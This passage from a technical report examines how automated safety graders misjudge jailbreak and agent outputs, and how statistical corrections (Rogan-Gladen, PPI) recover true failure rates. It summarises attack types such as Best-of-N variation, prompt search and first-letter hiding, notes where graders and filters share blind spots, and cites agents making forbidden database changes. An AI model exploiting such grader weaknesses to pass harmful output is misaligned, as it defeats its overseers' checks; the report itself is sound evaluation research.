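Whether these verdicts are errors depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Flagging a useless answer is a false alarm if a failure means the model gave someone real help with a harmful act, but correct if it means the model was willing to try to help. The labelling instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) use the first definition and tell labellers to look out for subtle factual errors. The study in the next part uses the second.

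### Graders on the outputs of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint from March, is the largest human audit in this report of how safety graders perform on attack outputs. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and gave them to four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B). They used five approaches. One repeated the request unchanged, three searched for or rewrote prompts, and the last, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 random variations of each request.

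A version of the StrongREJECT grader then scored every reply, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid contractors to label 4,272. A check of 90 of the contractors' labels showed 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. Labellers used a five-point scale on which partial compliance or worse counted as harmful. They judged whether the model complied with the request, not whether its instructions would work.

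The paper gives the total number of labelled replies as both 6,442 and 6,642. The correct total is 6,642, which is the sum of the two labelling batches and of the 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies. The paper also reverses the percentages, saying that 78% were harmful and 22% harmless. By the counts, 22% were harmful, which fits the paper's remark that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. So about four in five of the flagged replies that people labelled were false alarms.

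The researchers next tested four other graders on a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the graders scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy varied with both the attack and the model:

- On unchanged requests, the HarmBench classifier was as low as 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and reached 58% for the larger Gemma.
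- On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, the grader JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies best for one of the prompt-search attacks, with an AUROC of 0.64, and worst for a variant that uses a grader's feedback to guide the search, with 0.48. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.
- Smaller models' replies were slightly harder to grade than larger models' replies, on average.

Changing the graders' decision thresholds did not help, because an AUROC near 0.5 means that no threshold works well. On some requests nearly all the graders agreed and were consistently wrong, so agreement among them did not guarantee that they were right.

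### What the correction changes

To correct an attack success rate, the researchers multiplied it by precision, the share of flags that are correct. Several attacks then looked much less effective. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it.

A Best-of-N attack counts as successful if the grader flags any one of many replies, so even a small false-alarm rate adds up. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that on the 20 requests where a model was hardest to break, nearly all the grader's flags were false alarms, which occurred in about 1.4% of replies. At that rate, if errors were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one false success. When a tester compares a safeguard's results under one attempt and under a hundred, part of the difference comes from the grader having more chances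 to make a mistake.

Multiplying the flag rate by the grader's precision can only lower it, because this removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the grader missed. In the running example, 36 of 84 flags are correct, so the correction turns 8.4% into 3.6%, slightly below the true 4%. If the grader's sensitivity fell so that it caught only 19 of the 40 failures, the same correction would give 1.9%, less than half the true rate.

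### Why the audit says little about sensitivity

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot show how often this happens, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed. StrongREJECT's sensitivity is therefore unknown, and the other graders' sensitivity is known only for harmful replies that StrongREJECT flagged. The researchers left the passed replies unlabelled because most attacks fail, so labelling them would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

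The selection also makes the graders look worse than they would on all outputs. One grader had already wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the audit, which contained few of the plain refusals that graders classify easily. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with human labels on 596 replies, including unflagged ones. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Attacks that distort the text could explain some of the gap between these results and the audit's, but not the 45% accuracy on unchanged requests. Selection, and perhaps differences between the models, must account for much of that low accuracy. The finding that graders do little better than a coin flip holds for hard cases that another grader has flagged, but it isn't an estimate of their accuracy across a whole test.

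Results are more mixed in studies that also label outputs the grader did not flag. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests protections for software agents, researchers inspected equal numbers of attacks that the grader had marked as successes and as failures. They agreed with the final grader 98% of the time, and every error they found was a false alarm. Grading was easier in that study because an agent's actions leave a record showing whether the attack had its intended effect.

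Yang and colleagues found many more misses. Their seven graders caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe Chinese-language replies to disguised requests. When the harmful content was hidden in the first letters of successive lines, no grader caught more than 26%. For some role-play requests, one grader wrongly flagged nearly 99% or more of the safe replies. The exact figures are uncertain because models assigned most of the reference labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such large differences between attacks. Changing the mix of attacks between two tests is therefore likely to change the grader's error rates.

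### Filters compared with defences that rewrite the request

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, separate defences that screen a request and either block it or pass it on from defences that rewrite it before the model answers. A filter changes the mix of replies the grader sees, but it leaves each reply that gets through unchanged, so the grader's chance of judging that reply correctly shouldn't change. Rewriting a request can alter every reply, including the acceptable ones, so the grader's error may change even on the same task. These effects on grading are inferred from the two designs, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues do show how much the form of a reply can matter. On replies to one kind of disguised request, two graders' results differed by up to 40 points, in both directions. One of the two, a safety classifier, sometimes flagged replies that repeated a harmful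 intention but contained no harmful content.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran 300 attack attempts against Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, without protection and with each of seven safeguards. They counted how often the language-model grader refused to grade a reply, presumably because the content was harmful. Under the main attack, the grader refused 28 times for the unprotected model and 25 to 33 times for each of six safeguards. It never refused for the seventh, a filter built on a guard model (a language model trained to spot unsafe text), which had blocked nearly everything before the grader saw it.

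When their grader refused to grade a reply, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave it to a second grader, which judged 167 of the 240 refused replies across the whole study to be successful attacks. If they had counted the refusals as safe replies, the unprotected model's attack success rate would have been 66% instead of 74%, while the guard filter's would have stayed at 3%, shrinking the filter's measured benefit from 71 percentage points to 63. Grading errors that differ between safeguards like this can make equally safe systems look different, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, or reverse which safeguard looks better.

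The effect of a weaker safeguard can be as small as the grading error. One of the seven safeguards sends several slightly altered copies of the request to the model and takes a vote, which lowered the attack success rate from 74% to 65%. One author relabelled 618 replies without knowing the grader's verdict or which safeguard was used. Most were replies that the grader had labelled inconsistently or refused to grade. On this difficult sample, the grader caught 69% of the replies that the author considered successful attacks. Using the author's labels raised the attack success rate by 0 to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. A nine-point benefit can remain after a correction of that size, but a three-point benefit might disappear.

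Filters pose a less visible problem when the filter and the grader have similar blind spots. Developers sometimes use the same kind of model for both jobs, and LLaMA Guard 3 is a filter in *Depth, Not Breadth* and a grader in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests that graders share blind spots. For three of its four graders, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%, far below its usual level, on replies that all the other graders got wrong.

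Suppose that a filter in the running example blocks 30 of the 40 failures, and that all 30 are among the 36 the grader would have caught. Ten failures get through, and the grader catches 6 and misses 4. Its sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.60 only because the mix of failures has changed. The system is much safer, since the true failure rate falls from 4% to 1%, but the filter has removed the failures that were easiest to catch. If the filter's and the grader's mistakes were unrelated, sensitivity would stay near 0.90. No study described here measures how often a filter and a grader catch the same failures, so an evaluator who adds a filter would need to label some of the replies that the grader passes to estimate the grader's new sensitivity.

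## Measuring and correcting grader error on one model

Labelling the outputs that the grader passed takes the most effort in measuring its error, because most of them are acceptable and provide no information about missed failures.

### From outputs to error rates

The evaluator first needs a written definition of failure that both people and the grader can apply, including how to count partial answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends mixing human and automated grading only where people would largely agree.

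Next, the evaluator should finalize the grader's prompt using outputs excluded from the later measurement. If someone reads the grader's mistakes on the labelled sample and rewords the prompt to fix them, the measured error on that sample will be too low. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating.

The evaluator then draws a random sample of outputs, both those the grader flagged and those it passed, and asks people to label them. The labellers should not see the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommendation systems suggest items missing from a catalogue, lists as a weakness that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which biases labels towards that verdict.

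Sorting the labelled outputs into the two-by-two table gives the error rates, and each needs a confidence interval. In the running example, the 95% interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.96 for the sensitivity of 0.90, and from about 0.93 to 0.96 for the specificity of 0.95. (These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions.)

The error rates and the flag rate must also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for transaction agents, measured sensitivity per failure pattern, at about 0.2, but measured the flag rate per conversational turn. It therefore treats its estimate that the true rate is three to six times the flag rate as a rough illustration rather than a measurement.

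### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The flag rate equals the false-alarm rate plus J times the true failure rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides and dividing by J gives:

true failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening. In the running example it gives (0.084 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.034 / 0.85 = 0.04, or 4%. The subtraction removes the flags that would appear even if the model never failed, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage.

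The correction is useful for outputs that nobody has labelled, since on the 1,000 labelled outputs it only returns what the labels already showed. Suppose the developer runs the grader on another 10,000 of the old model's outputs, from the same mix of tasks, and it flags 840. The correction estimates that about 400 of the 10,000 are failures, although it can't identify which ones.

The correction sometimes gives impossible answers. If the grader had flagged only 4.5% of the new outputs, which is less than its estimated false-alarm rate, the corrected failure rate would be −0.6%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens when no true rate could have produced the observed flag rate with the assumed error rates. Those error rates may have come from an unsuitable sample or from too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders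 Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero would make it look sensible but hide the sign that the error rates may be wrong. If the grader flags nothing, no correction to the flag rate can recover the true rate.

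### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Dividing by J magnifies the chance variation in the flag rate. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the variance of the corrected rate would be:

variance = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / (number of graded outputs × J²)

For a given flag rate, halving J quadruples the variance of the corrected estimate, because the correction divides the variance by J². This multiplies the variance by about 1.4 when J is 0.85, 6 when J is 0.4, and 25 when J is 0.2. Li's coding graders have J values of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Fiedler cites a 2003 finding by Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw flag rate.

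In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates, which adds two more terms. Writing r for the corrected failure rate:

variance = [flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / graded outputs + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / labelled acceptable outputs + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / labelled failures] / J²

For the 10,000 new outputs, this gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 2.3% to 5.7%. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity term, even though the specificity estimate uses 960 labels and the sensitivity estimate uses only 40. The sensitivity term contributes 6% because r² is very small when failures are rare.

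An evaluator who treats the error rates as known would report an interval of 3.4% to 4.6%, which is far too narrow. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise this practice in COVID-19 surveys. The uncertainty it ignores can be large. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people, so the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 10%.

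The simple interval also becomes unreliable when there are few labels. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use Lang and Reiczigel's improved interval from 2014. It adds one correct and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, and about two flags and two passes to the counts behind the flag rate. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts off any part below 0 or above 1. In the running example, the improved interval is 2.2% to 5.8%.

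Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 graded outputs, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. Their 95% interval contained the true failure rate close to 95% of the time at every failure rate they tried. An interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few failure rates where the grader's false positives and false negatives canceled out.

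### How many labels to collect

The number of labels needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the grader's sensitivity or the model's failure rate.

For sensitivity, Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula by Buderer:

failures needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 5 points, the evaluator needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 true failures. If 4% of outputs are failures, the evaluator must label about 3,460 randomly drawn outputs to find that many. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. These are minimum figures. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, guidance on tests for an enzyme deficiency, recommends 158 cases for the same precision, probably because it uses a more cautious interval.

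With its 40 failures, the running example estimates sensitivity only to within about 9 points. That uncertainty matters a lot for estimating how many failures the grader misses, but it barely affects the corrected failure rate. If the true sensitivity were 0.85 or 0.95, the corrected rate would be 4.25% or 3.8% instead of 4%. Just a one-point change in specificity would move it to 2.9% or 5.1%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a related method. When 4% of outputs are failures, a small error in specificity biases the estimate 24 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. An evaluator who mainly wants the failure rate should therefore measure specificity more precisely than sensitivity. By Buderer's formula, estimating a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,820 acceptable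 outputs, which requires a random sample of about 1,900.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to split a fixed number of labels between failures and acceptable outputs. The evaluator labels a small pilot set, such as ten of each, to get rough error rates, and then applies this approximate rule:

labelled failures / labelled acceptable outputs = flag rate / (1 − flag rate) × √(missed-failure rate / false-alarm rate)

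With the running example's rates, 400 labels would go to 46 failures and 354 acceptable outputs. If the developer had graded enough outputs to make the flag rate effectively certain, this split would give a margin of about 2.6 points on the corrected failure rate, compared with 3.4 points for an even split.

However, the rule minimises uncertainty only about the failure rate, so with 46 failures the margin on sensitivity would still be nearly 9 points. The evaluator also needs to know which outputs are failures before choosing them, which usually means having a stock of known failures. Finding 46 by random sampling would require labelling about 1,150 outputs, and an evaluator who had done that would have no reason to discard most of the labels.

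### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses labels only to learn the grader's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample from the model under test, it wastes some of their information, because the share of failures among them already estimates the true failure rate. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels to measure the grader's average error directly:

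PPI estimate = flag rate on unlabelled outputs − (flag rate − true failure rate on labelled outputs)

In the running example this is 8.4% − (8.4% − 4%) = 4%. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity, or divide by J.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts:

PPI++ estimate = true failure rate on labelled outputs + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled outputs − flag rate on labelled outputs)

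The evaluator chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the running example the best value is about 0.39, well below 1, because most flags are false alarms and a higher flag rate is therefore only weak evidence of more failures. If the grader flagged 9.4% of the new outputs instead of 8.4%, the estimate would rise from 4% to about 4.4% with PPI++ and to 5.2% with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

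Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all three methods. Applied to the running example's 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled outputs, they give these approximate intervals:

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, ignoring the grader | 2.8% to 5.2% | 1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.3% to 5.7% | 1.7 points |
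| PPI | 2.5% to 5.5% | 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | 3.0% to 5.0% | 1.0 point |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the grader, and grading more outputs would not help. Even with unlimited graded outputs, the margin of error would be 1.6 points for Rogan-Gladen and 1.4 for PPI. The raw flag rate of 8.4% is still much worse, because it lies outside all four intervals.

Lee and colleagues identify when the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates a failure rate more precisely than using the same number of human labels to measure it directly. By their formula, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 gives a more precise estimate only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. Many safety tests have failure rates below that range. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two replies, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough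 to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### How the methods compare when the grader is weak

Chen and colleagues prove that, when samples are large and the labeled examples are chosen at random, the Rogan-Gladen correction has a higher variance than PPI unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve when verdicts are yes or no. Maximum likelihood, which estimates the failure rate and both of the grader's error rates together, achieves the same variance.

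They then simulated tests of 2,000 outputs with 20, 100 or 200 labels, failure rates of 10% to 90%, and sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8. All the corrected methods produced 90% intervals that contained the true rate about 90% of the time, although the Rogan-Gladen intervals contained it too often when there were few labels and the grader was weak. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (J = 0.2), Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

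The gap was also large on real data. Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and repeated the split 1,000 times. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as intended. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide, covering most of the possible range. In some cases, uncorrected intervals never contained it.

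PPI++ works better with a weak grader because λ shrinks towards zero as the verdicts become less informative, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. It can't make a bad grader useful, and with only 20 labels the interval is wide whichever method the evaluator uses.

The squared correlation between verdicts and labels, ρ², determines how much the grader adds. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of labels that would be equally precise without a grader:

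effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all outputs)]

In the running example, ρ² is about 0.36, so combining the 1,000 labels with the grader's scores gives as much precision as about 1,490 labels alone. If half the outputs were failures, the same grader would have a ρ² of 0.72, and the equivalent number of labels would be about 2,900. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and says a grader below 0.2 isn't worth using. The grader here falls short of 0.4 despite its J of 0.85 because ρ², unlike J, depends on how common failures are.

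Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per model and won't report statistics for fewer than 15. These samples are too small to measure rare failures well. At a failure rate of 4%, a random sample of 30 outputs has a 29% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the basic form of PPI++ would set λ to zero and estimate a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues modify maximum likelihood to try to get more out of a few labels. They use the labels to find a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, then keep the estimates within those ranges. This adds a small bias but reduces variance. When they estimated how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe replies, with Llama-3.3-70B as the grader, the average squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. A version that grouped outputs by the grader's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when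 labels were scarce. But if the ranges are wrong, the bias remains however much data the evaluator collects.

### Where the labels must come from

PPI and PPI++ assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model on the same tasks, and that the labelled ones were chosen at random. Estimating the failure rate from labels alone requires the same assumptions.

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled outputs as on the outputs under test, but the failure rate may differ. An evaluator can therefore use a labelled set that contains far more failures than the model normally produces.

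Suppose the developer in the running example labels 200 failures and 200 acceptable outputs, and the grader flags 180 of the failures and 10 of the acceptable outputs. The sensitivity is still 0.90 and the specificity 0.95, so the Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 4%. In the labelled set, however, the flag rate is 47.5% and the failure rate is 50%. PPI adds this 2.5-point difference to the estimate, raising it from 8.4% to 10.9%. PPI++ would be further off, because it gives more weight to the labelled set's failure rate. Lee and colleagues also found that PPI became biased in simulations where the labelled set's failure rate differed from the test's, while the Rogan-Gladen correction did not.

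The Rogan-Gladen assumption can fail too, if the labelled outputs are easier or harder to grade than those under test. If the 200 acceptable outputs were mostly plain refusals, the grader might wrongly flag only 2% of them instead of 5%. The corrected failure rate would then be (0.084 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 7.3%, nearly twice the true rate. The labelled set therefore needs the same kinds of failures and acceptable outputs as the test, though failures can be more or less common in it. If the grader's error rates vary with some feature of the output, such as its length or type of task, Edwards and colleagues advise letting sensitivity and specificity vary with that feature, which requires separate labels for each group of outputs.

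Fiedler describes labels for the Rogan-Gladen correction as belonging to the grader and labels for PPI++ as belonging to the model under test. Rogan-Gladen labels could in principle be reused for several models, but only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them (non-differential error). PPI++ is generally the better choice for an evaluator who can label a random sample of the current model's outputs, because it is more precise and does not assume that the grader's error rates are stable.

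Chen and colleagues outline an extension in which an output's chance of being labelled can depend on the grader's verdict, as long as the evaluator knows that chance and weights the labels accordingly. For example, a developer could label every flagged output and one in ten of the passed ones, then count each label on a passed output ten times. This finds more failures for the same labelling effort, but each missed failure in the sample counts as ten, so the estimate of missed failures can vary widely.

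## Comparing two versions or two safeguards

Developers often care less about a model's exact failure rate than about whether a new version fails less often than the old one, or which of two filters lets through fewer harmful replies. These comparisons still need the correction for grader error, even though the same grader scored both systems. Its errors cancel only partly when it errs at the same rates on both systems, and when the rates differ, the worse system can appear better.

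### The two parts of a comparison error

Let D be the true change in the failure rate (new minus old), p the new system's true failure rate, and J the grader's Youden's index on the old system. For each system, the flag rate equals the false-alarm rate plus that system's J times its true failure rate. Writing the new system's error rates as the old ones plus a change gives:

new flag rate = old false-alarm rate + J × p + d

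d = (change in sensitivity) × p + (change in false-alarm rate) × (1 − p)

Subtracting the old flag rate leaves a measured difference of J × D + d. The comparison error, e, is the measured difference minus the true one:

e = d − (1 − J) × D

Li states this formula for pairs of agent versions and traces it to epidemiological work from 1954 and 1977. The first term, d, is the differential part, which appears only if the grader's error rates differ between the two systems. The second term, J × D, is shrinkage, which makes a real difference look smaller. The measured difference has the wrong sign when d has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger than J × D in absolute value.

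In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues described earlier, two equally safe systems scored 46% and 60%. D is zero, so there is no true difference to shrink, and the gap comes entirely from d. The grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both 14 points higher on the second system, so d is 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14 points.

Shrinkage is proportional to the true difference, but d is not, so d dominates when two systems are close. Suppose the true failure rate in the running example falls from 4% to 3% with a new version of the model. Shrinkage reduces the measured improvement by only 0.15 of a point. But if the new version's refusals are wordier and the grader's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, the flag rate goes up from 8.4% to 8.5%, and the improvement looks like a slight regression.

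A grader can therefore rank a wide range of systems well and still be unreliable when comparing systems of similar quality. In *GAUGE*, the automated evaluation ranked 25 customer-service agents in nearly the same order as a verifiable reward did (rank correlation 0.94). But according to Li, it favoured the worse agent in some close pairs. Fiedler warns that near-ties remain fragile when a grader's J looks similar on both models.

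The formula uses overall error rates, so a change in which tasks fail can produce d even if the grader's error rates on each task are the same for both versions. In that case, only the tasks on which the versions' outcomes differ affect the comparison. Suppose a new version stops failing 30 tasks and starts failing 50 others, a net increase of 20 failures. If the grader's J is 0.9 on the first group and 0.5 on the second, the expected number of flags changes by 50 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.9 = −2. The new version looks slightly safer because its new failures are on tasks that are harder to grade.

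### A hidden regression and a reversed ranking

The table shows two invented cases, with counts per 1,000 outputs. The first compares the old version, from the running example, with a newer one. In the second, a developer is choosing between safeguards A and B.

| | Old version | New version | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 40 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
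| Failures caught | 36 | 32 | 57 | 45 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| Grader's false-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| False alarms | 48 | 46 | 19 | 18 |
| Flag rate | 8.4% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 6.3% |

In the first case, the true failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%, but the flag rate falls. The differential part of the error is −0.50 × 0.08, or −4 points, and shrinkage subtracts another 0.6 points. The total error of −4.6 points turns a true rise of 4 points into a measured fall of 0.6 points. Grading more outputs would only make this false improvement look more certain, and with 20,000 independent outputs per version it would be statistically significant.

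Sensitivity would have to fall by more than 42.5 points, to below 0.475, to hide this regression completely. Gaps of 50 points are possible between some of Li's coding agents, but the gap between the stronger and weaker halves was only about half that. A 25-point fall, to 0.65, would raise the flag rate to 9.8%, so the developer would see a regression of 1.4 points instead of 4.

Safeguard B lets through 50% more failures than safeguard A, yet the grader flags fewer of B's outputs. This could happen if B is a filter that blocks the same obvious failures the grader would have caught, leaving the ones that both miss. Differential error shifts the measured difference by about −4.1 points and shrinkage by −0.2, so B's true disadvantage of 3 points appears as an advantage of 1.3.

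Labelling even a small random sample of the outputs that the grader passed would probably have exposed the mistake. A random 100 of A's passed outputs would contain 0.3 failures on average, and a random 100 of B's would contain 4.8. Checking false alarms would not expose the mistake, because the false-alarm rate is the same for both safeguards. Labelling the flagged outputs would not expose it either. About 75% of A's flags and 71% of B's are correct, so multiplying each flag rate by its precision gives 5.7% for A and 4.5% for B, and B still looks better.

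### Comparing safeguards in practice

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with and without safeguards. One safeguard checked the evidence before the agent changed the database, a second sent rejected changes back for correction, and a third ended the conversation if the agent could not fix them. A GPT-4.1 mini grader gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it graded them twice. But it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the benchmark's own check and flagged 17 of the other 1,153.

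The grader's J is about 0.06 when measured against that check. If its error rates stayed the same, a safeguard that reduced failures by ten percentage points would lower the flag rate by only about 0.6 points, which would be easy to mistake for no effect.

Im instead used a simple rule to compare the safeguards, checking whether the agent changed the database in a task that called for no change. This happened in 11.1% of conversations without safeguards, and the safeguards did not reduce that rate significantly. In two retail conversations that Im traced, the first safeguard wrongly rejected valid requests because it received only a shortened record that left out the order's status or the customer's authentication. The grader passed both conversations, so it missed the harm done by the safeguard.

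The choice of grader also changed the direction of the errors. Two people confirmed 11 forbidden database changes in a sample of 120 conversations. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 in the main test, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the company's policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct.

Attacks can also introduce differential error. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues showing that common graders count some hallucinated replies as successful attacks. Attacks that append nonsense strings may produce more of these replies and so appear more effective than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the grader's performance separately for each target system and, where relevant, each attack method.

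They also point out that, even with a perfect grader, two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing. An attack called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for a rival called GCG. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% from a single reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

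Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% that an earlier comparison reported for its best attack, although the two figures come from different graders. A developer comparing safeguards should therefore give attackers the same number of attempts against each one.

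### Release decisions on 20 pairs of versions

Li tested how often grader error changes a decision to release a new version. Before reading any verdicts, Li selected 20 pairs of successive releases from the 35 coding agents described earlier. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and the other eight changed the scaffold, the reasoning effort or the model variant. For each pair, Li calculated a 95% interval for the change in the share of problems solved, once from the repository's tests and once from each of the three graders' verdicts. Li counted a change as an improvement if its interval was entirely above zero.

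According to the tests, nine of the new versions were better, none was significantly worse, and eleven comparisons were inconclusive. The graders disagreed with the tests in 11 of the 60 combinations of grader and pair. In eight, the grader declared an improvement that the tests did not establish, and in three it missed one that they did.

Two of the eight decisions came from one pair, a change of scaffold and settings for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the tests, the share of problems solved changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. Grading by GPT-5 mini showed a gain of 8.0 points and grading by GPT-6 Sol showed a gain of 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero. Some of the upgrades may still have helped, since the tests' best estimate was positive in six of the eight decisions, but the graders' verdicts made the gains look more certain than the evidence allowed.

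Averaged over all 60 combinations, the graders overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points. Li estimates the differential part of this error at 6.8 points in the new version's favour, so shrinkage must have cancelled about 4 points of it. The average error understates how differently the graders treated the two versions. The differential part was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations (53%), compared with about 1% in simulations of a grader that treats all agents alike on the same problem.

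However, the number of changed decisions is not evidence of differential error. The same simulated grader disagreed with the tests in about 33% of decisions, compared with the 18% that Li observed. The real graders got the sign of the difference wrong in 18% of comparisons, compared with 21% in the simulation. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent tasks, the graders' decisions differed from the experts' in 32% of comparisons, compared with 50% in the simulation.

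The simulated grader does badly because the coding graders' J is so low that non-differential error alone would shrink most real improvements until they were inconclusive. In Li's data, differential error usually favoured the newer and better version, which partly offset the shrinkage and made real improvements easier to detect, but also made some unproven improvements look real. In safety decisions, missing an improvement may delay a release, while accepting a false one may put a less safe system into use. A simple count of disagreements doesn't capture this difference.

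A grader's agreement with human or test labels is a poor guide to whether it will rank two models correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when we know only that a grader agrees with the reference labels at a rate r on every model, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). The grader in the running example agrees with the labels on 94.8% of outputs, so its ranking is guaranteed only for differences above 10.4 percentage points.

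They also describe how a grader can reverse an entire ranking. Suppose the grader answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a model correct whenever their answers match. Suppose also that every model gets right everything the grader gets right, plus some questions the grader gets wrong. The grader marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score. This is an extreme case, but when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a large multiple-choice test, graded the ten leading models in the same way, their ranking changed considerably.

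### The reversal on τ-bench

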